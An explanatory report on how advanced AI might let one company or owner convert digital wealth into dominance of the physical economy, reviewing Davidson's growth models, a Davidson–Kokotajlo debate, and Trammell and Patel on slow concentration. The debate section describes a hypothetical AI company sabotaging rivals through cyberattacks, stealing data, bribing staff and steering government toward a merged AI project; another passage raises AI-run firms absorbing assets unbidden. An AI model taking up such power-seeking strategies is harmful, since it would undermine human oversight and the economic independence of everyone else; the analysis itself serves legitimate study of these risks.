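# How AI could turn one owner's digital wealth into control of the real economy, and what could prevent it

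## What it means to turn digital wealth into control of real assets

Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask whether advanced AI could make one owner rich enough, and quickly enough, to buy or build a dominant part of the physical economy. The question combines two old subjects, the concentration of wealth and the power of large firms, with the newer subject of software that may do much of the work people are now paid to do. Most of the writing on it is speculative. So far there have been high valuations, record share sales and very large orders for computing capacity, but nobody has seen one owner come to dominate the physical economy this way.

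The worry is that a single owner could exchange fast-growing digital wealth for so much of the physical economy that everyone else would depend on that owner's decisions. In a hypothetical case, an AI company's models learn to do the work of engineers, lawyers and traders, and within two years investors raise its value from $1.5 trillion to $6 trillion. The company sells new shares and buys gas-fired power stations for its data centres. It pays with more shares for a maker of industrial robots, whose owners are glad to hold a rising stock, and borrows to buy a transformer factory. It then spends its revenue on plants in which its robots build more robots. Every seller agrees to the price. Ten years later, a steelworks in another country rents the company's machines, buys its electricity and runs on its software, and has no other supplier to turn to when the company changes the terms of the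 contract.

In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar treats this as one of three ways AI could concentrate power. The other two are seizing institutions outright and interfering with people's ability to understand what is happening. She expects the three to reinforce one another, and calls the economic routes "quite speculative".

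### Digital wealth, real assets and control

Digital wealth means claims whose value comes mainly from software, AI services or financial markets, such as shares in AI firms, tokens, trading profits and revenue from AI services. Real assets are land, energy, factories, robots, chips and infrastructure, together with the companies that own them. Physical capital is the produced part of real assets, which includes robots but not land. Conversion is any step that turns digital wealth into real assets. A share in an AI developer that owns data centres is partly a claim on buildings and machines, so this report classifies such a share by where most of its value comes from.

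Digital wealth depends on law at least as much as wealth in land does. Blair Fix, in his blog Economics from the Top Down, compares Bill Gates, who charged for his operating system and enforced his rights in it, with Linus Torvalds, who gave Linux away. Both systems spread across the world, but only Gates made a great fortune from his. Fix concludes that wealth is the right to exclude other people, not a stock of things. That goes somewhat too far, since a power station still produces electricity when its ownership is in dispute. But a court or legislature can shrink a digital fortune by limiting the owner's right to exclude others, without touching any machines.

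Ownership is legal title to an asset or to a share of it. Control is the power to decide how people and machines use the asset, and an owner's control can be larger or smaller than their share. For example, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and his six co-founders hold about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But a majority of the seven directs a single special-class share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, according to bdnews24's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The founders' control is still limited, because an independent body elects most of the board.

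Contracts can also let a company use assets it does not own. Anthropic has committed more than $600 billion over a decade to about eight partners, including at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google for cloud computing. The agreements let it use data centres that others own, but it must pay for much of that capacity whether or not it uses it.

### Why a valuation is neither cash nor goods

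A company's market value is the latest price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Only a small part of the shares trades on any day, but those trades set the price used to value all of them. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) put Anthropic's value on 19 November 2026, its first day of trading, at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and about $1.75 trillion at the close. Its value fell by about $260 billion in an afternoon, although its computers and contracts had not changed. Market value also depends on which shares are counted. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) noted that the $1.5 trillion includes stock options and restricted stock, and that the value without them is about $1.1 trillion.

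The public offering and a private sale of shares raised a final total of $119.5 billion in cash before expenses, only about 8% of the $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If every other holder had also tried to sell, the selling would have pushed the price down, an effect that traders call market impact.

Investors price a company by estimating its future income and discounting it, which means that they count a dollar due in ten years as worth less than a dollar today. The economist Irving Fisher illustrated the principle with an orchard in 1907: "the value of the apples produces the value of the orchard". A steady income Y that lasts forever is worth Y/r, where r is the discount rate. A claim on $50 billion a year is therefore worth $1 trillion at a rate of 5% and $1.25 trillion at 4%, even though the income is the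 same.

Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler quote Fisher in *Capitalization*, a chapter of their book *Capital as Power*, to dispute that a company's market value reflects its capital goods. Their best-known example compares two American companies in 2005. Microsoft's market value was $283 billion, nearly 26 times General Motors' $11 billion. But General Motors owned plant and equipment that had cost $78 billion, compared with $2.3 billion for Microsoft, and employed 335,000 people, compared with 61,000. The usual explanation is that Microsoft's value lay in know-how, which balance sheets mostly leave out. Nitzan and Bichler reply that nobody can measure know-how independently, so no evidence could refute this explanation.

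Whoever is right about that, Microsoft could have offered about 4% of its shares at those prices for all of General Motors and gained control of 33 times as much plant as it owned. The deal would have been less attractive than those figures suggest, because Microsoft would also have taken on a company with about $464 billion in liabilities. Still, a highly valued software firm can sometimes acquire a lot of machinery for a small part of its stock.

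How much digital wealth can acquire depends on when it is spent. Nitzan and Bichler also trace Tobin's Q, the market value of corporate shares and bonds divided by the cost of replacing the companies' plant and equipment. For American corporations between 1932 and 2006, it averaged 1.24 and ranged from 0.6 to 2.8. The higher the ratio, the more sense it makes for a shareholder to build new plant rather than buy a company that already has some.

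Finally, an owner with cash still has to obtain goods, and their supply may be limited. If turbine makers have full order books, a rich buyer can outbid others for the next turbine, but about the same number will be made that year.

### Five routes of conversion

The simplest route is to sell shares and buy assets with the proceeds. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion by selling new shares to investors, which could in principle pay for power stations, land or a controlling stake in a manufacturer. Founders can also raise cash by selling their own shares, but they usually give up the votes attached to them.

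A buyer can also pay with shares instead of cash. In February 2026 the Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the stake was to convert into shares of the rocket maker SpaceX after the two companies merged. A stake in an AI developer thus becomes a stake in a firm with factories and launch sites, without anyone having to find a buyer on the open market. Humain gains more physical wealth this way but hardly any control, because it is a minority shareholder.

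Borrowing lets the owner keep the shares. Suppose a founder pledges stock worth $100 billion, a bank lends her $30 billion against it, and she buys a port. She keeps her votes and gains from any later rise in the share price. But if the stock falls far enough, the bank can demand more collateral or sell the pledged shares, and she may have to sell the port to keep them.

The fourth route is to build new facilities out of revenue, as when an AI firm spends its earnings on a robot factory. This adds to the world's physical capital, whereas buying an existing factory only changes who owns it. The firm's revenue must exceed its costs for this to work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.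 A company with such losses expands on its investors' money, which brings it back to selling shares.

The last route starts in an agent market, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its proposers call it a sandbox economy. The agents might, for example, pay each other in credits for data and computing time. An owner whose agents have built up a large balance could then exchange the credits for dollars and buy a warehouse. Whether she can do this depends on the market's permeability, which is how far events and money can pass between it and the human economy. The credits buy nothing outside the market if no exchange will take them, and they are effectively money if every exchange takes them freely.

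### Growth, substitution and the capital share

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is then constant and roughly equal to 70 divided by that percentage. At 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes don't change.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate rises over time. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), expects this once AI and robots can do all human work, because output could then pay for more labour, which would produce more output. He illustrates it with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y(t) is an economy's output at time t, Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output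 would become infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), so the equation can describe growth only for a limited time.

Faster growth can widen the gap between two economies on the same growth path. In Davidson's example, one economy is 50% larger than the other, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% annual growth. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large. He adds that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth by much, and that the leader's advantage shrinks if others copy its technology.

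The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or good can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio in which they use the two when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, the two are gross substitutes, and the one that becomes cheaper takes a larger share of spending. If it is below 1, they are gross complements, and the share spent on the one that stayed scarce rises. For example, if software and electricity are gross complements, very cheap software could raise the income of power station owners.

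The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. Hadshar puts pay for human labour at around 50% of world GDP, or roughly $50 trillion a year. If AI systems did that work, much of that money could go to their owners, and the capital share would rise.

### How large the two sides are

Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. According to a footnote in the newsletter edition of the Forethought essay, this figure comes from multiplying a world GDP of about $100 trillion by a capital-to-GDP ratio of 4. The ratio is in line with the economists Piketty and Zucman's finding that wealth in eight rich countries was 400–600% of national income in 2010, but wealth includes land. Hoffman, in *Is GDP a Kind of Factory?*, cites an estimate that land makes up about half the value of American residential property.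 For machines, buildings, robots and infrastructure alone, $400 trillion is therefore more likely too high than too low. The error matters less in arguments about fast growth, because a growing stock needs only one fewer doubling to reach a target half as large.

Hadshar observes that no company has revenue as high as 1% of world GDP. Walmart has the most, at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion GDP. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because GDP counts only the value a firm adds, and most of Walmart's revenue goes to its suppliers.

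The leading AI developers have much lower incomes, and their figures are not equally reliable. Anthropic has published a prospectus. OpenAI is still private, although its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed its valuation in a television interview, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026).

| Figure | Amount | What it rests on |
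|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, value at the close on 19 November 2026 | about $1.75 trillion | Stock market price, fully diluted (Marketplace) |
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company figures (*Anthropic's IPO*) |
| Anthropic, revenue in the first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company figures (*Anthropic's IPO*) |
| Anthropic, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company figures (Khaleej Times) |
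| Anthropic, annualised revenue on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | The company's own run rate, in its filing (Khaleej Times) |
| OpenAI, value in November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Price in a private funding round (Journal du Net) |
| OpenAI, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | Press reports; no public accounts (Interfax-Ukraine) |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue in October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source, speaking to Reuters (The Paypers) |

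Auditors check the annual accounts in an American prospectus but usually not the quarterly ones, and a run rate is only recent revenue scaled up to a year. For OpenAI, Friar spoke of 70% growth from the second quarter to the third, while the press reported a rise in revenue of about 50%. Neither problem changes the order of magnitude. Anthropic's run rate equals about 0.07% of world GDP, and OpenAI's is lower.

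The AI firms look far larger by valuation. Apple ($5.1 trillion), Microsoft ($3.8 trillion), Nvidia ($3.6 trillion), SpaceX (about $1.95 trillion), Anthropic and OpenAI are together valued at about $17.5 trillion. That is a little over 4% of Davidson's $400 trillion, on the generous assumption that all six could exchange every share at the quoted price. The six firms also have many different owners.

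### Five positions on what could happen

Davidson considers it plausible, though unlikely, that one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel describe a slower concentration, in which capital fully replaces labour and nearly everything ends up with those who were wealthiest at the transition and who save and invest the most. Others worry less about any particular owner than about firms in which AI systems make the operating decisions, whoever legally owns them. These AI-run firms could take over assets through ordinary trade without anyone having decided that they should. Sceptics answer that land, energy and machines would become more expensive as digital wealth grew, so their present owners would collect much of the gain and bottlenecks would slow the rest. Some writers expect governments, or whoever else commands force, to decide the outcome. The essay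 *Dos Capital* points out that groups with much wealth and little power have commonly had their property expropriated.

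## The view that one company could outgrow the rest of the world

In a Forethought essay, Tom Davidson asks whether one economy could dominate all the others just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He makes the case for countries first and turns to a single company in an appendix. He describes his conclusions as "lightly held", and nearly everything in the argument is a model or a guess about technology that does not yet exist.

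### Why the largest economy could pull away

In Davidson's equation, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, because growing output pays for more AI and robot labour. If k is 0.05 and t is in years, an economy of size 1 starts out growing at 5% a year, and an economy of size 0.5 at 2.5%. After 10 years, the larger has reached 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the smaller 0.5/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.67, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. After 19 years, their sizes are 20 and about 0.95, and the ratio is 21, even though the smaller economy has stayed 20 years behind the larger on the same growth path.

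This result depends on how growth responds to size. Davidson's equation is the solution of dY/dt = kY². With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, growth would be exponential and the ratio would stay at 2. With an exponent below 1, the larger economy would grow at a lower percentage rate than the smaller one, which would catch up over time. Any exponent above 1 lets the leader pull away, although it may take much longer than in the example.

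Economists disagree about whether AI would speed up growth this much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Even then, total output could grow explosively while thousands of owners kept the same shares of it, so Davidson needs further assumptions to get from fast growth to one company outgrowing the rest of the world.

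### Objections for countries, and whether they apply to a company

The first difficulty with this view is that countries that trade heavily with one another grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world alone.

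Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1 to 3 today to 8 to 3, giving the United States about 72% of world output. The same rise would take China to two thirds. The United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half, so as a bloc they would not need such a large rise.

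A company starts much further from outgrowing the world than a country does. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026 was about 0.07% of world GDP. Under Davidson's equation, an economy of that size would need a k more than a thousand times that of the rest of the world just to grow as fast. The argument for countries relies on the advantage of size, which works against a company, so Davidson's company scenario relies on a temporary monopoly instead.

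A second problem is that no country makes everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on specialised firms in several countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could withstand a break in trade. Even if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still be ahead, and with very fast growth it would soon recover the loss. It could also reduce its dependence on other countries gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserve its lead. The objection is stronger against a company, which makes far fewer things than a country and has to obtain ore, electricity, machine tools and land from owners who can refuse to sell or raise their prices.

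Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that technology spreads to competitors. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can copy it, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. AI has already spread this way. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train models on the outputs of one they pay for, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

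Davidson expects ordinary commerce to spread the technology even if one country has a large lead. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI firms would earn the most by selling their services abroad. In his example, American AI systems show workers in Germany how to build robots with existing German machines, and those robots then build the next generation there. A single AI seller can charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several compete, the German firms might keep most of them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies and citizens richer.

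He considers diffusion less of a problem for a company, because a single management can refuse any sale that would help a rival. This is true only while the company has no close competitor. If a second firm offers nearly the same AI, customers who are refused can buy from that firm instead, and the technology spreads anyway.

A final objection is that outgrowing the world could set a precedent that endangers the winners. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that some might accept the risk, and that AI might help them make binding promises. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking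 away. The objection has little force against a company, because its board can usually keep a division from leaving with its factories.

Davidson deliberately left military force out of the essay. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected in an exchange that Davidson posted under the Forethought essay. He pointed out that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a far richer country would probably find a way to disable its rivals' arsenals eventually, and that it could also control the long-run future by settling space.

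Davidson argues that a lead gained through faster growth might not last, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would then catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a leader that claimed the rest while it was ahead could make its advantage permanent. Davidson leaves open whether the first to reach space could claim everything or only a share in proportion to its economy.

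### How a company might do it

Davidson's scenario begins with a company that becomes the only supplier of the most advanced AI. It might gain a lead of some months by being the first to automate its own research. It could then extend that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, which it could afford if its demonstrations attracted more investment or its better algorithms let it earn more from each chip. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals through cyberattacks. Meanwhile, it would fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government dependent on its services.

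A company with a monopoly on AI that can automate research would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, because its AI systems would do far more cognitive work than humans. It would still need machines to act on its designs, so in Davidson's scenario it acquires more than half of the world's physical capital before its monopoly ends. The monopoly could end within months or a few years, as soon as another developer automates research and obtains a similar number of chips.

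He rules out buying that much. Even $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, is small compared with a world stock of about $400 trillion. Because each purchase reduces what others own, the company would own as much as everyone else combined after buying $200 trillion. At that rate it would take two centuries, even if prices did not rise and nobody else built anything. Selling shares would not speed this up much, because the six highly valued technology firms described earlier are together worth about $17.5 trillion, less than a tenth of the amount needed.

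The remaining option is to build physical capital, using machines that make more machines. Davidson "generously" assumes that the company first acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before its monopoly ends. If that capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion ($1 trillion × 2⁹), more than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns.

The calculation is very sensitive to the doubling time. Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings. If the company's stock doubles every d years and everyone else's every D years, it overtakes them after 8.6/(1/d − 1/D) years. The table applies this formula to other assumptions.

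| Company's doubling time | Growth in the rest of the world | Time until the company overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | About 8.6 months |
| 1 year | None | About 8.6 years |
| 1 year | Doubles every 2 years | About 17 years |
| 1 year | Doubles every year | Never |

Davidson estimates a doubling time of about one year just after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of human work. At that rate, the company would need to keep its monopoly for most of a decade even if nobody else built anything. If its technology spread and others began to build half as fast, it would need about 17 years.

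One reader of the essay suggested that a company with so much skilled labour would not need half of the world's physical capital. This depends on how easily skilled labour can replace machines, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose output equals the square root of the product of capital and labour, which implies an elasticity of 1, and the company has 100 times as much effective labour as everyone else. It could then match their output with a hundredth of their capital, or $4 trillion, which it would reach in only two doublings. But if labour and machines are strong complements, as Davidson assumes, much of the extra labour would add little output. Better engineering plans do not produce more steel, for example, if the furnaces are already full. The company would then still need close to half of the world's machines.

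### Why Davidson came to think it more plausible

Another reader asked why Davidson took the doubling time from the moment of AGI instead of from a later point, when growth would be faster. Davidson replied that he had been considering what happens when rivals develop AGI too. If the rivals still owned most of the world's physical capital, their next doubling would produce more machines than the company had ever built. They would therefore learn more from production, improve their designs faster and stay ahead.

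He then added a note to the essay saying that this reasoning gave too much weight to experience in production and too little to intelligence. He now thinks the relevant moment comes just after a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster until the gains run out. Only then would rivals match the company's cognitive labour. By then the company would have much better AI than it started with, and would have had longer to experiment with robots. It would also have built several generations of machines, learning from each, while the rest of the world might have built the same quantity in one large batch.

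Davidson sketched a way to model this, in which the growth rate of the technology for making physical capital is

g_A = (KᵃCᵇ)^λ × A^(−β), with a + b = 1.

Here K is the amount of physical capital produced, C is cognitive labour and A is the level of technology. λ measures the benefit of doing research in sequence, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Progress depends mainly on building things if a is close to 1, which favours the rest of the world because it has more physical capital, and mainly on thinking if b is close to 1, which favours the company.

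He also made some assumptions less favourable to the company. He now considers $1 trillion of starting capital too high and a nine-month lead generous. In the scenarios he finds most plausible, the company has a lead of about six months and about $250 billion of physical capital, and the number of robots doubles in about a month at the end of the software explosion and faster after that.

With a constant doubling time of one month, $250 billion grows to $16 trillion in six months, only 4% of the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. To overtake them in that time, the company's growth would have to accelerate. The reader who questioned the starting point had calculated that in the original nine-month race, an initial doubling time of about 2.4 months would be enough if the speed of replication doubled with every three doublings of the stock. If the same acceleration applies to Davidson's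 revised figures, the company passes $400 trillion after about four months, with two months to spare. The outcome therefore depends on a rate of acceleration that nobody has been able to observe.

In the essay, Davidson calls it "plausible" but "unlikely" that a company could outgrow the world. The company would need a strong monopoly on frontier AI and machines that replicate very quickly. Governments would also have to leave it alone, even though its factories could make weapons, which would give governments good reason to intervene. After revising his assumptions, Davidson considered the scenario more plausible, but said he would still bet against it on economic grounds alone.

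### A company that trades its way to dominance

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argued for a more confident version of this view in a long exchange with Davidson in the comments. His 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, uses historical analogies to argue that one project could gain a dominant lead even if AI progress were gradual.

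In Kokotajlo's version, the company, which he calls OpenBrain after the fictional developer in *AI 2027*, sells drugs, films, games, software and consulting to the rest of the world. It spends the income on raw materials and human labour, which it uses to build a robot economy that doubles in size quickly. It keeps its best AI and machines for itself and sells the second-best, which are still well ahead of anything its rivals offer. Once the robot economy is large enough to supply itself, it outgrows everyone else, and the money that paid for it loses most of its value.

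This removes one difficulty in Davidson's scenario, the need to start with a very large stock of capital, because customers finance the company's build-up by paying for products they want. Customers would have little reason to object to any single trade. The company also does not need to buy their factories, since it is trying to make those factories unimportant.

Davidson first doubted that the company could keep its technology to itself. He argued that if AI speeds up the design of new machines a hundredfold, it should speed up copying by as much, since competitors start with a finished product to study. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the competitors have equally good AI. Human engineers without it would still take months or years to understand a new machine, and by then the company would have replaced it with a better one. Davidson estimated that if software progressed as fast as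 in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would give the company roughly a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He agreed that copying might then be too slow. But if the software explosion ended years before the build-up of robots did, others would obtain equally good AI in time to compete.

Davidson pointed out that the company's incentive to guard its technology also depends on what it sells. If it designs and makes its own robots, it loses money when a German manufacturer uses its AI to copy them, so it would try to prevent the copying. A firm that only sells access to its AI has no such reason to refuse, because it earns fees from both the copier and the original designer. Kokotajlo's scenario therefore requires a company that has moved from selling AI into making physical goods.

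Davidson's other main doubt concerned suppliers. The company would grow faster with the knowledge and machines of existing firms, but those firms might demand a large share of the profits in return. He noted that ASML has a strong monopoly and could wait six months to deal with the next AI developer instead. Kokotajlo answered that OpenBrain could buy ASML in a hostile takeover, steal its data, bribe its employees, or pay its suppliers to switch sides. He added that few other suppliers are as hard to replace. Davidson did not think theft would work, because such firms keep their most valuable data on machines with no internet connection and in the heads of their staff. He said going to ASML's suppliers would delay the company by many months, since ASML's factories were built from years of those suppliers' output. He also pointed out that governments could tax any production on their territory,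 and Kokotajlo agreed that they would collect a substantial share.

Both men accepted that the company might not need existing industry at all. Kokotajlo thought there was a between 5% and 50% chance that superintelligent systems could design and build microscopic self-replicating machines in under three months, using experiments in laboratories around the world. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. The only evidence either offered was that past technologies, such as nuclear weapons, would have sounded just as fantastic in advance.

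In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo wrote that a few months after his 2019 post he had realised that one of its key arguments was "importantly flawed". The review also describes a trade-off that matters for OpenBrain. A project that keeps its innovations to itself benefits from being the only one to use them, but it gives up income and may lose to competitors that sell theirs. Selling its second-best products avoids this problem only if they are still better than its competitors' best. If OpenBrain's lead is small, it must either sell its best technology or lose customers, and with them the income that pays for the robots.

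For this reason Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the company might stop its rivals from catching up. If it could sabotage other developers for years, ASML would lose the option of waiting for a second customer. Davidson doubted that an American company could do this to its domestic competitors, because cyberattacks are illegal and victims might detect them, legislation is slow, and governments do not usually let one private firm monopolise a critical technology. The reply, apparently from Kokotajlo, was that companies often break the law when they expect to get away with it. In an atmosphere of emergency, the leading developer might also persuade the government to merge all the country's AI projects to beat China, and end up running the merged project.

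## The view that ownership would concentrate slowly, through saving and better returns

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect that once machines can do all work, the people who are already richest, or their heirs, will end up with nearly everything if they save and invest enough. Trammell is an economist at Stanford and the research organisation Epoch, and Patel hosts a podcast about AI. The process they describe needs neither a race nor a monopoly. It is slower than the one Davidson and Kokotajlo imagine, in which a company races to build machines before its lead in AI runs out.

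On this view, an owner turns digital wealth into real assets through ordinary reinvestment. Suppose an owner's shares in AI firms pay her $10 billion a year, and she spends almost all of it on robots, power stations and stakes in manufacturers. These assets also pay her an income, which she invests too. Her share of the world's real assets rises as long as her wealth grows faster than everyone else's.

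Trammell and Patel do not predict when full automation will arrive. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. The survey predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Why accumulation has limited itself so far

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital and labour have been gross complements, which means that extra equipment adds little without more workers to use it. As owners accumulate capital, the return on each unit falls, and wages rise because each worker has more equipment.

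Suppose capital receives a third of national income, and its owners double the capital stock while the number of workers stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the return on each unit of capital falls by three quarters relative to wages. There are twice as many units, so capital's income halves relative to labour's, and the capital share drops from 33% to 20%. If the elasticity is 2, the return falls by only about 30% relative to wages, and the capital share rises to 41%.

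Most of the evidence suggests an elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also note that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests labour was the scarcer input. Piketty's evidence for the opposite view is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the 20th century, yet their capital share dipped instead of rising. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the opposite pattern after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and prices.

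Full automation here means that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. Some people might still work, but production would no longer depend on them. Additional robots would be useful without additional workers, so the return on capital would hold up as the stock of capital grew, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%.

Trammell has since become less sure of that last step. In an interview with Patel in June 2026, he called the effect of full automation on the capital share "ambiguous", because people might soon have all the automated goods they want and spend the rest of their money on services they prefer from humans. He still expects new automated products to absorb most spending, as new goods have in the past. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) adds that the capital share could settle well below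 100%, because capital stops accumulating if its return falls too low to cover depreciation and reward savers for waiting.

### How unequal ownership is at the start

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth but changed it after UBS took the source report offline. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, incomes would become about as unequal as wealth.

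In practice, rich and poor households own different kinds of assets. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots. Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and the rich own most of them. The wealthiest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half hold 1%. From these figures, Trammell and Patel infer that the Gini coefficient for public stocks is well over 0.9, although they know of no direct estimate.

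They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95 after full automation. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But even 0.95 is compatible with many owners. It would result if 5% of Americans, or about 17 million people, owned equal shares of everything and the rest owned nothing.

### Why the gap would keep growing

Inequality would settle at some high level if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect people's saving rates and returns to differ, so they think inequality would keep rising.

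A small difference in returns can have a large effect on ownership if it lasts. Suppose one owner has 1% of all wealth and earns 25% a year, everyone else earns 15%, and they all reinvest everything. The ratio of her wealth to theirs starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.25/1.15 each year. It reaches 1 after ln(99)/ln(1.25/1.15) ≈ 55 years, when she owns half of everything, and after another 55 years she owns 99%. The others still become richer in absolute terms, as their wealth grows about 2,200-fold in the first 55 years.

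The time she would need to reach half depends much more on the difference in returns than on her starting share. Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at $400 trillion, so a 1% share is $4 trillion, more than the market value of Microsoft. If she started with only $1 trillion, she would need about 72 years instead of 55. But if she started with 1% and earned 16% a year instead of 25%, she would need about 530 years. If she earned 25% but spent two fifths of that return, her wealth would grow at 15% like everyone else's, and her share would never rise.

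The example also assumes that she can always find more investments that pay 25%, even when she has half the world's wealth to invest. If the best opportunities are limited, her return will fall as her wealth grows.

Historically, the rich have saved a larger share of their income than the poor. Trammell and Patel think the reason doesn't matter, as long as some people keep saving more than others. Fortunes usually break up because an heir spends them, and they expect families to guard against this with trusts that pay descendants without letting them sell the assets. Charitable foundations could also grow, because although American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, this would hardly slow them down if returns were several times as high.

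The rich can also earn higher returns, because some investments have fixed costs that only a large investor can afford. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Trammell and Patel emphasize private firms, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% when they wrote. More of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, so large investors who can examine it will pay more than the public. If a few people owned nearly everything, firms would also have less reason to go public, because everyone else would have little money to invest.

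Trammell and Patel gave xAI as an example of a company closed to ordinary savers. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, and both SpaceX and Anthropic are now publicly traded, so leading AI firms don't necessarily stay private. But Anthropic was already worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, and the gains up to that point had gone to its founders, employees and earlier investors. Some of the public can share in such gains indirectly by owning shares in listed companies like Microsoft, which own stakes in private ones like OpenAI. Trammell and Patel also accept that AI might make it easier to value private firms or to pool small savings, though they doubt that the gap in returns would disappear.

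People who start without capital would have fewer ways to catch up. Today a young worker can save part of her wages, a poor country can import machines for its underused workers, and an entrepreneur can build a fortune from an idea. All three depend on human labour being valuable. If AI systems started new companies, the profits would go to whoever owned those systems.

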